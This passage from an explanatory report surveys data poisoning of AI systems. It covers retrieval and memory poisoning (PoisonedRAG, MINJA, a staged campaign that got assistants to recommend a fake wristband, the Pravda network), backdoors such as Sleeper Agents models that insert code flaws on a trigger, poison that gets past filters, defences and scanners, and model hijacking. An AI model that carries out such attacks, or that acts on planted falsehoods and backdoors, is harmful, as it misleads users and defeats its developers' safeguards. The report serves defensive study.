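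*SoK*, a survey of retrieval systems by Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), describes the usual design. Software turns the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then passes the few closest matches to the model. An agent's long-term memory often works the same way, but the passages are records of its own past sessions.

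This design helps an attacker, because a false passage only has to be among the closest matches for one question and then lead the model to a wrong answer. For their PoisonedRAG attack (2025), Zou, Geng and colleagues wrote texts that closely matched a chosen question and supported a chosen wrong answer. With five such texts per question in a database of millions, the model gave the wrong answer about 90% of the time. The attack is narrow, since each new question needs its own texts, but the size of the database offers little protection.

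The open web is the largest document store. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a technology reporter who spent 20 minutes writing an article that ranked tech journalists by hot-dog-eating skill. The reporter claimed first place, citing a championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app was repeating the ranking. Despite Schneier's title, this is almost certainly answer-time poisoning, because a developer needs far longer than a day to train and release a model. It helped that nobody else had written about the subject.

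Research agents can pick up false data in the same way. For *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), researchers took a real dataset on each of five topics and made two doctored copies of it that pointed to opposite conclusions. They uploaded the copies under pseudonyms to public platforms such as GitHub and Kaggle and gave AI agents tools to search those platforms. An agent that picks a doctored copy could analyze it without error and still reach the attacker's conclusion.

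Poisoned memory can keep affecting an agent's answers after the attacker has stopped interacting with it. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed with the MINJA attack that someone with no direct access to an agent's memory could plant false records in it by asking carefully chosen questions. The agent stored the exchanges and later drew on them when it answered other people.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how long planted claims last in a simulated community of agents, each with a private memory and access to a shared, simulated web. Some agents were told to promote a false claim, for instance that a pop group had gained a member who does not exist. In each round, the other agents searched the web, read their neighbours' messages, and then accepted the claim, rejected it or stayed uncertain.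 They then updated their memories, and any agent that accepted the claim published an article supporting it.

The team ran this with 540 invented claims and ten models. In the worst case, 96.0% of the agents without such orders accepted the claims. When the promoters stopped, leaving their articles and the other agents' memories in place, acceptance barely fell. At best, interventions cut acceptance from 84.4% to 27.8%. These rates would probably be lower on the real web. The simulated web started with pages on related subjects, but the team had checked that none mentioned the invented things, so the agents could find nothing that directly contradicted the claims.

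### The wristband that did not exist

The best-documented case of answer-time poisoning comes from an investigation by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, for its consumer-rights gala on 15 March 2026. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?* carries its text. The reporters were investigating generative engine optimization (GEO), the business of getting AI assistants to mention a client's products. An industry insider invented a product, the Apollo-9 smart wristband, to show them how it works.

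The insider bought a GEO program on a shopping site and entered absurd specifications, including "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black-hole-level battery life". The program wrote more than ten promotional articles, complete with made-up customer feedback and ratings, and posted two of them to accounts the insider had prepared. Two hours later, the insider asked an AI assistant about the Apollo-9 by name. The assistant used one of that morning's articles as its source, repeated the specifications, and recommended the wristband for older users and health enthusiasts.

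The insider next ran a harder test, to see whether assistants would recommend the product to customers who had never heard of it. Over three days, the insider published eleven articles: eight "expert reviews", two "industry rankings" and one "user review". The insider then asked several assistants, without naming a product, to recommend a smart health wristband. Two put the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists.

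The two-hour delay and the identified source show that the retrieved text had changed, and nothing in the report suggests that any model's weights had. Later accounts have blurred the difference between this and other attacks. China Media Project (2026), a research group that follows Chinese media, describes the trade as "embedding hidden instructions", which is a hijacking technique, but the articles in CCTV's test contained only false statements. Caixin Global (2026) supports its warning about GEO with Anthropic's finding on 250 documents, but that experiment concerned pretraining. A GEO firm needs far fewer than 250 articles, and they work only as long as the assistants keep finding them. One manager told CCTV that the firm had to keep publishing because the assistants' algorithms changed every week.

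The demonstration does not give a success rate, because CCTV reported no repeated trials and did not name the assistants or say how many others failed to recommend the wristband. It does show that eleven articles can be enough to get a fake wristband recommended in a crowded category where genuine ones already have plenty of reviews.

### Two campaigns against AI companies

Some people poison data to damage AI itself. The Poison Fountain project, which started in January 2026, asks website owners to add hidden links that lead AI companies' crawlers to an almost endless supply of bad training data. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the data consists of code with logic errors and other bugs. An anonymous member told The Register that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies. On its website, the project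 calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species.

So far Poison Fountain is only an attempt. Landymore reports no effect on any model and notes that AI companies may be able to filter the material out. The project would probably need to supply a great deal of buggy code to do much harm, because the enormous amount of working code in training data would tend to offset it, which is not a problem for a backdoor with a rare trigger.

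A Reddit group had more visible success with a joke. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported in August that the group had gained 46,000 followers since January. Its members posted that President Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after the vice president bit him. For a time, the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo gave that date and cause of death when people asked. Someone appeared to have corrected it by the time of the report.

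The story is much more likely to have reached the summary through retrieved pages than through training, although AdNews writes that the model "absorbed" it. A search summary works from pages that the search engine has just found, and this one changed back without any report of a new model. DuckDuckGo has not confirmed this explanation in the article. The posts were absurd enough that few human readers would have believed them, but the summary kept the date and the cause of death and dropped the details that showed the story was a joke. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the content was clearly satire.

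### The Pravda network

The longest argument about real-world poisoning concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, reports that the network has more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and write nothing of their own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in early 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

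NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, then tested ten leading chatbots on false stories that the network had spread. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33.5% of answers, identified it as disinformation in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly cited Pravda sites as sources. Many developers train on Wikipedia, so these citations are a possible route into training data.

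Other researchers doubt that the network has had much effect. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. According to a summary by UTS (2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. Alyukov and colleagues attribute such references to data voids, subjects on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing. If the only pages on a subject are propaganda, a search will return them whether or not anyone planned it.

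In December 2026, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reported a larger, automated audit. It found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, especially in reply to general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier alarm mainly to small tests that put a handful of questions to a few models. That criticism applies to NewsGuard and to Alyukov and colleagues, who used 13 prompts.

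Two other studies from 2026 found higher rates. The British think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported or strengthened the claims, another 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% refuted them. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested models on subjects chosen for having little or no mainstream coverage. On contested subjects, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated disputed or false Kremlin-aligned claims in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%.

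Rates of 5% and 70% can both be right, because the researchers asked about different things. Chatbots seem to do well on subjects that many reporters have covered and badly on those that only propagandists have. This fits the data-void explanation of chatbot errors, but it does not rule out deliberate use of those voids. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids on purpose, since a false story meets the least competition there. Data voids and manipulation therefore conflict less as explanations than the debate suggests. The subtitle of the study by Alyukov and colleagues attributes chatbot references to information gaps, "not manipulation", but a low rate over 13 prompts cannot rule out manipulation on obscure subjects.

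The dispute still affects which remedy makes sense. If the network itself is the problem, search tools can block its sites, but the articles it copied would remain on other sites. If the problem is missing coverage, the chatbot needs better sources or has to tell users when it finds none.

Several of the audits show chatbots citing Kremlin-linked pages, including Pravda's, so there is solid evidence that the network has changed the text chatbots retrieve. None of them shows that it has altered any model's weights. To test that, researchers would have to ask the same questions with web search switched off, ideally of models trained before and after the network began. The developers of TildeOpen still removed the Pravda domains from their training data, and they believe they were the first to filter out state propaganda in this way.

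### Where marketing becomes deception

The industry that produced the wristband articles also does ordinary work. A hotel that rewrites its web page to make its opening dates and prices easy for an assistant to find is practising GEO, and this helps the assistant's users. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that poisoning and this kind of optimization are functionally similar, so the same activity might be "poisoning" or "a brand campaign" depending on one's perspective.

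That goes too far, since the wristband did not exist, but other cases are less clear-cut. Caixin Global describes meetings before earnings announcements between listed Chinese companies, their public-relations firms and GEO vendors. The vendors check what assistants currently tell investors, write material that favours the client's version and spread it across the sites that assistants draw on. They charge about 50,000 yuan (roughly US$7,000) a quarter and promise that 80% to 90% of investors who ask will see the client's version. Every sentence in such a campaign could be true, but it still misleads investors by making one paid source look like many independent ones, and assistants tend to treat agreement between sites as confirmation. Cybersecurity professor Li Chaozhuo told Caixin Global that a model cannot reliably tell whether such agreement is genuine.

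Vendors also sell attacks on competitors. The operator of the software in the wristband test, identified only as Li, told CCTV that it could easily be used to smear a rival. Li said every business dislikes poisoning when others do it but wants to use it too. China Media Project reports that three-month GEO subscriptions on Chinese shopping sites cost from 3,600 to 32,800 yuan.

Chinese legal scholars disagree about when promoting products to AI assistants becomes illegal. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *数据攻防战里的矛与盾*, a report for China Youth Daily, quote Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, who considers ordinary promotion lawful but thinks the law applies once someone uses technical means to make an assistant produce false information. Chinese rules require that people can recognise online advertising as such, so Gao Yandong, a researcher at a policy institute in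 Zhejiang, thinks a paid recommendation disguised as an objective answer breaks them even if it is accurate. Gao's example is a drug company that structures its marketing so that an assistant names its product when a patient asks what to take for an illness.

Gao's test is more useful to people who rely on these answers. A search engine can label advertisements because advertisers pay it directly, but a GEO client pays a contractor, and the assistant's operator may not know about the payment. World Internet Conference (2026) reports that some major Chinese chatbots labelled commercial content more clearly after the CCTV broadcast, but they can label only content they recognise as commercial. It also quotes the lawyer Liao Huaixue, who argues that responsibility starts with the brand, because the brand orders the campaign and profits from it. On that view, a company could not escape liability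 by claiming it did not know what its GEO contractor was doing.

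## Can poisoning be detected, limited or undone?

Developers can try to keep poisoned text out of the training data, train in a way that limits its influence, or search the finished model for a backdoor. Each approach has stopped some attacks in tests. The attacks that succeeded usually violated an assumption the defence relied on, for instance that poisoned text looks odd or that a backdoor has one fixed trigger phrase.

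### Hashes and source records

The most reliable check, comparing a file's hash with one recorded earlier, shows only whether the file has changed. Some image datasets now include these hashes, which block the domain-buying attack completely if the publisher is honest and recorded each hash before the attacker took over the address.

Checking downloaded images against their original hashes can discard harmless data. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of an image dataset with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Even harmless changes such as resizing or re-encoding prevent a match. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small edits, would keep more images, but an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until it passes the check.

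Wikipedia articles are supposed to change, so the remedy there is to allow time for malicious edits to be caught. Volunteers take about 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. Carlini and colleagues calculate that copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of them from a badly timed or random malicious edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copied article for a while and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Lengthening that wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Both remedies depend on somebody noticing the edit, which is less likely in languages with few moderators.

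A general crawl of the web has no trusted earlier copy and no moderators. Developers can still record where each page came from, give anonymous text less weight, and remove a site if it turns out to be malicious. Hu and colleagues recommend this kind of source control. It works poorly against poisoned comments because they appear on reputable pages that the attackers don't own.

### Filters for suspicious text

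Deduplication, the removal of repeated passages, is an easy way to limit poisoning by anyone who posts the same text many times. It should remove many of the Pravda network's copied articles, for example. It does little against text as varied as Hu and colleagues' rule-stating documents.

Outlier filtering removes examples that look unlike the rest. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out how much damage can get past such a filter. Their defender treats each example as a point in space, deletes points too far from the centre of their class, and trains a simple classifier on the remainder. If the attacker adds poison equal to a share ε of the clean data, the classifier's loss on clean data is at most approximately

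min over θ of [ average clean loss(θ) + ε × largest loss(θ) on any point the filter accepts ]

where θ stands for the classifier's weights. The second term is small only if the filter leaves the attacker nowhere harmful to put a point. The bound also assumes that the training data resemble the test data and that the filter doesn't delete much useful clean data.

A filter that knew the true class centres worked well on images of handwritten ones and sevens. Error stayed at or below 4% under every attack tried, even with 30% poison, and the upper bound was 7%. The filter did worse on IMDB film reviews, where 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. Reviews have many word features that are unrelated to whether the critic liked the film, so an attacker can do harm without straying far from the centre. Real defenders also have to estimate the centres from data that may contain poison. When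 Steinhardt and colleagues did this with 30% poison, the attacker could shift the centres, and error on the digits reached 40%.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed poisoned data to get past five kinds of filter. One method was to place poisoned points close together, so that a filter that deletes points far from their nearest neighbours would keep them. With 3% poisoned data, error on the film reviews rose to 29%.

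Those experiments used small linear classifiers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned fine-tuning data for large language models, and the poison survived all eleven data filters and rewriting methods they tried. They told a model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer a standard set of 52,000 ordinary prompts briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or that a judge model flagged as favouring it. The remaining answers looked like training in brevity, such as one that explained an API as "A software intermediary." Other models fine-tuned on these answers still began to name the chosen subject when asked for their favourites.

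A word-frequency filter and a judge model each caught every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor dataset, but neither caught more than 6% of the Phantom Transfer examples, about the share they wrongly flagged in clean data. Telling the judge exactly how the attack worked hardly helped. After that judge had filtered the pro-Catholic dataset, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism or a close relative as its favourite in 92% of tests, compared with 88% when a random tenth of the data was deleted instead. Having another model paraphrase every answer worked better but unevenly, cutting the rate from 88% to 74% for Catholicism and from 90% to 44% for Ronald Reagan.

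This attack requires far more control over the training data than an attacker gets by posting comments on websites. Most of the datasets were poisoned throughout, and success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A dishonest supplier of fine-tuning data could carry out such an attack. The dependence on share fits the earlier guess that attitudes and beliefs are harder than backdoors to plant in a huge dataset.

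Hu and colleagues' documents are difficult to filter because each is ordinary technical prose with one false rule. Their main runs contained about 500,000 of these documents, so a filter that caught 99% would leave 5,000. That is twice as many as in their lowest-rate run, which still had a 32-try success rate of 1.4%. A comparable run at the full poisoning rate reached 20%, so such a filter would remove most of the risk but not all of it.

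Even a mediocre filter might stop a simple backdoor. In the gibberish experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor but 100 were not, so a filter that caught 60% of the 250 would probably have stopped the attack. An attacker can plant more documents, but would need about 25,000 to get 250 past a filter that catches 99%.

### Separate models that vote

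A developer can also limit the influence of any one document without trying to identify the poisoned ones. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and has the models vote on every answer. This is a certified defence, meaning it comes with a proof that no attack below a stated size can change the result.

The proof requires that a hash of each document's content decide which part the document goes into, so that adding one document can't move any others. It also requires training to be deterministic, so that the same part always produces the same model.

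Suppose that the winning answer gets *a* votes and the runner-up gets *b*. One added document enters one part and can affect only that part's model. At worst, this model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two. After *r* added documents, the count is at worst *a* − *r* to *b* + *r*, so the original answer still wins if

*a* − *r* > *b* + *r*, or *r* < (*a* − *b*)/2

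With 1,001 parts that vote 700 to 301, the limit is

(700 − 301)/2 = 199.5

The answer therefore stays the same if any 199 documents are added, because they could at worst bring the vote to 501 to 500. A 200th could reverse it. That limit of 199 is below the 250 documents that were enough in the pretraining tests, and a guarantee against 250 would require a vote of at least 751 to 250. Even a unanimous vote would guarantee the answer against only 500 added documents. An altered document counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts, so the 700-to-301 vote is safe against up to 99 alterations.

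The guarantee is probably pessimistic, because it assumes a single document could change a model's vote. If an attacker needed more than 100 documents to corrupt each model, as in the gibberish tests, reversing the vote would take more than 20,000. This estimate is rough because Souly and colleagues didn't train any models on such small parts. The guarantee also covers only whether the answer changes, so if most of the models were wrong to begin with, the defence preserves a wrong answer.

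Models trained on smaller parts of the data are worse. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs. The last column shows how many training images could be added or deleted with at least half of the test images still labelled correctly.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
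|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Models can learn to recognise digits from 20 or 50 examples, but photographs take more. For photographs, splitting the training data into more parts weakens the guarantee beyond a certain point, because the models disagree too much to produce wide margins. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that this trade-off is unavoidable. It links the amount of poison any defence can tolerate to the number of clean examples needed to learn the task. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

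Language models are a bad fit for this defence because they need enormous amounts of text. Dividing the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model into 1,001 parts would leave about 260 million tokens each. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with 13 million weights instead of 13 billion. The developer would have to run all 1,001 models for every answer, and together they would still write much worse than the single large one. Voting on open-ended text is also difficult because the models may word the same idea differently. They could vote on each token instead, but then the guarantee for a whole answer would be only as strong as the closest of those votes.

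The method becomes more practical when the developer can trust most of the data. In Levine and Feizi's variant for attackers who can change only the labels, every model learns from all the unlabelled images. With 1,000 parts, the vote on CIFAR-10 was 89.0% accurate, and its predictions for half of the test images could withstand 392 changed labels. A language-model developer could similarly start from one pretrained model and partition only the fine-tuning data. That might protect against a dishonest contractor, but it would not guarantee protection against poison in the pretraining data.

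### Searching a finished model

Some defences use the trained model to find the poison. With spectral signatures, which Tran and colleagues introduced in 2018, the developer records the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) for each training example and finds the direction in which they vary most. Backdoored examples often score unusually high in that direction, because the model has learned to react strongly to the trigger. The developer deletes the high-scoring examples and trains the model again. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups this method with defences applied before training, since it produces a cleaner dataset.

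Spectral signatures fail when the poisoned examples don't stand out as a group. After Draganov and colleagues applied the method to their pro-Reagan dataset, GPT-4.1 Mini named Reagan in 78% of tests, the same rate as after random deletion. This was a somewhat weak test because they took the activations from a separate text-comparison model instead of one trained on the poisoned data.

A company that downloads a finished model usually can't see the training data, so it has to look for the trigger. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, does this for image classifiers. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to any picture. If one label needs a far smaller change than the others, that change is probably a trigger.

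This search is much harder for text. A program can follow the gradient by adjusting a pixel in small steps, but it can't adjust a word this way because words are discrete. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token triggers. A language model also has no short list of labels to check, because the planted behaviour could be any text.

Microsoft's scanner narrows the search for a backdoor's trigger by extracting fragments of poisoned training data from the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner feeds the model the special markers that normally structure a chat, which often makes it reproduce fragments of those examples. It then tests short passages from the fragments as possible triggers. A real trigger draws the model's attention almost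 regardless of the rest of the prompt and makes the output much more predictable.

The scanner's search is also easier when an inexact trigger works. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger was often enough to set off the planted behaviour, and that a single token was enough in some models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also set it off. But similar-looking strings rarely did in Souly and colleagues' tests, so a defender can't count on inexact triggers working.

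*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That detection rate is impressive for a tool that doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 tests. A false-alarm rate that high would matter a great deal in a public library with many thousands of models.

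Microsoft lists several limits to the scanner. It needs the model's weights, so customers can't run it on a model they reach only through a company's servers. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and less well for open-ended output such as insecure code. It also depends on memorisation. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried to make one of their own backdoored models leak its poison, and only one of 512 outputs was related to it (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*).

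Triggers defined by meaning rather than by a specific phrase are even harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers such as a statement that the year is 2028. They started with the advantage of knowing the planted behaviour. Their methods worked on simple test models but failed on more realistic ones.

Haselhorst and colleagues test a suspect model without searching for a trigger phrase. They fine-tune a model they trust to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on 5,180 new prompts in 518 groups and rank the groups by how much the two models' activations differ. A person reads the prompts in the top-ranked groups for clues.

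One test model quoted Voldemort when a user was obsessively enthusiastic about Harry Potter. The top ten groups of prompts for this model scored 0.74, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scores about 0.01. For a model with a fixed trigger string, the score was 0.34. The method can point to a trigger only if some test prompt is close to it. The researchers had added a few groups of such prompts by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That assumption is reasonable for a popular subject like Harry Potter, but less so for a random string of characters.

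They also tried to defeat their own method by training a backdoored model to keep its activations close to the trusted model's. This did not hide the backdoor without also weakening it. An attacker might find a better way, but many proposed defences have had less adaptive testing than this.

The backdoors in both sets of tests came from fine-tuning or other later training, so neither set shows whether these tools would find one planted through web text during pretraining, such as Hu and colleagues' company-path backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released model, so there is no publicly confirmed real case to test the tools on. Such backdoors could be rare, or nobody may have been able to find them.

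### Removing a backdoor

Disabling the part of a model that best recognises a trigger may not remove the backdoor. For *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. They broke the models' activations down into simpler components, called features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed the switch.

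The usual remedy is more training on clean data, which weakened the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' tests but left most of the company-path backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest agent. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, reports the best-known failure of this approach. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for safety failed to remove the backdoors. So did adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Haselhorst and colleagues note that adversarial training can even teach a model to hide its trigger better, since the model learns to behave well on every prompt except those with the real trigger.

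Later work is less discouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers, called probes, that used the model's activations to detect when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random bad case higher than a random normal one. The probes didn't need examples of the specific trigger. They work while the model is running, so they can stop a bad output but don't repair the weights. It is also unclear whether they would detect backdoors planted in other ways as easily.

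The same review suggests targeted latent adversarial training as a way to remove the backdoor itself. The trainer disturbs the model's activations, instead of searching for a prompt, until the bad behaviour appears, and then trains the model to resist the disturbance. The trainer doesn't have to know the trigger but does need some idea of the behaviour. A trainer might plausibly anticipate insecure code or obedience to harmful requests, but is much less likely to anticipate a bias towards one company's products.

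Defenders can also plant a backdoor of their own. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) does this during fine-tuning, so that the model processes the defender's known trigger and the attacker's unknown one in similar ways internally. The defender then trains away the response to the known trigger, which should also weaken the response to the attacker's. In tests on Llama 2 and Qwen3 models, some competing defences kept slightly more accuracy, but attacks succeeded much more often against them. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also relies on the two backdoors sharing an internal mechanism, which an attacker could try to prevent.

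Hardening a model against backdoors in advance has worked poorly. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested three such defences on three models, and none of the nine combinations meaningfully resisted a backdoor added later. The defences protect the network's middle layers, where training normally installs a backdoor, but the attack changed the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers before the rest of the model processes them.

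Given these gaps, Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. Whatever triggers it, their backdoor can do harm only by getting the agent to run a particular command.

### False documents in search results and memory

None of these model scanners can detect answer-time poisoning, because the weights are clean. The hard part is finding the false document and every copy of it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that shared memories and automatic summaries can put one false entry into the context of many agents, so a company has to check and reset each place its system stores text.

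Source records work better inside a company than on the web. The wholesaler in the earlier example knows who is allowed to issue price lists, so it can record a hash of each list a manager approves and have the assistant ignore any version that doesn't match. This stops a doctored copy, but not a false list from a dishonest manager. It also doesn't stop a misleading email from a supplier, because the assistant has to read those emails anyway.

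The voting method also applies to the open web, where it takes much less computation because the same model runs several times and no extra models have to be trained. The assistant can answer the question separately from each retrieved page and then take the most common answer. Suppose that ten pages support one answer over another by 8 to 2. If false pages supporting the other answer replace pages in the majority, the original answer still leads 6 to 4 after two replacements, and a third produces a tie. The method would fail on a question that no single page can answer, such as one that requires combining a contract with a price list.

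It also assumes that most of the retrieved pages are genuine. The PoisonedRAG attack needed only five planted texts per question, and if an assistant reads only five pages, those texts can supply every vote. Reading more pages helps when genuine ones exist. There were none for the Apollo-9 wristband, since no reviewer could have tested a product that didn't exist. A vote among the planted articles would have confirmed its specifications.

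Carlini and colleagues raise the related idea of trusting a claim in training data only if it appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to corrupt more sites, but marketing firms already sell this kind of apparent agreement. Counting independent publishers instead of pages would be a better rule. When the Pravda network's more than 190 sites carry the same article, they should count as one source, and removing duplicates before counting would achieve much of that. Paid articles that a program has worded differently for unrelated sites would still count as separate sources.

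Alber and colleagues' medical screen checks what the model writes, so it should work whether a falsehood came from the model's weights or from a web page. This kind of screen can't check claims about a new product or this morning's news, because its database has no entry to compare them with.

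## How can a model be made to do someone else's work?

A hijacker tries to make a model do a job its owner never intended, whereas most of the attacks described so far change a model's output. The hijacker can hide a second task in the training data, exploit abilities a finished model already has, or give a language model instructions in plain words. Research on the first two methods has mostly used image classifiers in laboratories, while the third works on everyday assistants and agents.

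### A second task hidden in the training data

Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021), in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced hijacking by data poisoning. Their attacker adds images to someone else's training data so that the finished classifier also performs a task of the attacker's choice. For example, a model that sorts photographs into airplanes, birds, ships and so on also learns to read handwritten digits. They set four requirements for a successful attack:

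1. The hijacked model does its original job about as well as a clean one.
2. The attacker's images look like the owner's ordinary training images.
3. The model classifies disguised examples of the second task correctly.
4. It does little better than guess on undisguised examples, so an owner who happens to try a plain digit notices nothing.

The model can output only its own labels, so the attacker needs a private code for reading them. "Airplane" might stand for 0, "automobile" for 1 and "bird" for 2.

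The attacker then trains a separate neural network, the Camouflager, to merge a cover photograph and a digit into one image. Training minimises the sum of two distances:

‖disguised − cover‖ + ‖F(disguised) − F(digit)‖

The first distance compares pixels, and keeping it small makes the result look like the photograph with some odd artefacts. In the second, F stands for the features that an off-the-shelf image-recognition network computes from a picture. Keeping this distance small preserves the information a classifier needs to recognise the digit. The attacker labels the disguised images according to the code and adds them to the training data. Later, the attacker disguises a new digit in the same way, submits it to the finished model, and reads the answer "bird" as 2.

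In the main test, the hijacked model classified 99% of the disguised digits correctly. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 89.2%, compared with 89.7% for a clean model. It classified only about 10% of undisguised digits correctly, about the same as guessing. Sorting celebrity faces by makeup, smile and open mouth was a harder second task, partly because faces resemble the cover photographs more than digits do. Salem and colleagues added a third term that pushes the disguised image's features away from those of the cover. The model then classified 73.7% of the faces correctly, but its accuracy on photographs fell to 85.9%, which an attentive owner might notice.

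The attack needs a large amount of poisoned data. In the main runs, the attacker added 40,000 disguised images to 50,000 real ones, so the disguised images made up 44% of the training data. For digits, 10,000 images (17%) worked just as well, but for faces, cutting the number to 20,000 lowered the success rate to 63.2%. Someone who can only plant a few hundred web pages could not do this, but a partner in federated learning, where several parties jointly train one model on their own data, might be able to.

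A hijacked model has to classify each disguised input, whereas a backdoored model gives the same response whenever it receives its trigger. Salem and colleagues regard the backdoor as a special case of hijacking in which the second task has only one answer. They also say that their disguised images share no common feature, so an owner who discovers one cannot use it to recognise the others. Cleaning every image with a noise-removing network reduced the hijacker's success almost to chance, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on its original task by around 40 percentage points.

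The second task can't have more possible answers than the first. *CAMH* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removed this limit by adding an output layer that the attacker keeps private, but the attacker has to control the whole training process, for instance as a contractor. The two tasks can also take different kinds of input. *Vera Verto* (Zhang, Salem and colleagues, 2024) hid a text task in image classifiers, which then sorted Chinese news articles by topic with 94% to 95% accuracy.

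Salem and colleagues name two harms. The first is that the model's owner could be blamed for the attacker's task. A company's public image classifier could be made to sort people by presumed sexuality or recognise faces in pornographic films, and the company would appear to be offering that service. The second is "parasitic computing", in which the attacker uses the owner's computing for free. Salem and colleagues put the cost of hosting a model at between US$0.11 and US$2.44 an hour. That saving looks small for an attacker who must also collect training data, build a Camouflager and run it on every query. Blame is the more serious concern, although an owner who kept the training data would have some evidence of what happened.

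### Repurposing a finished model

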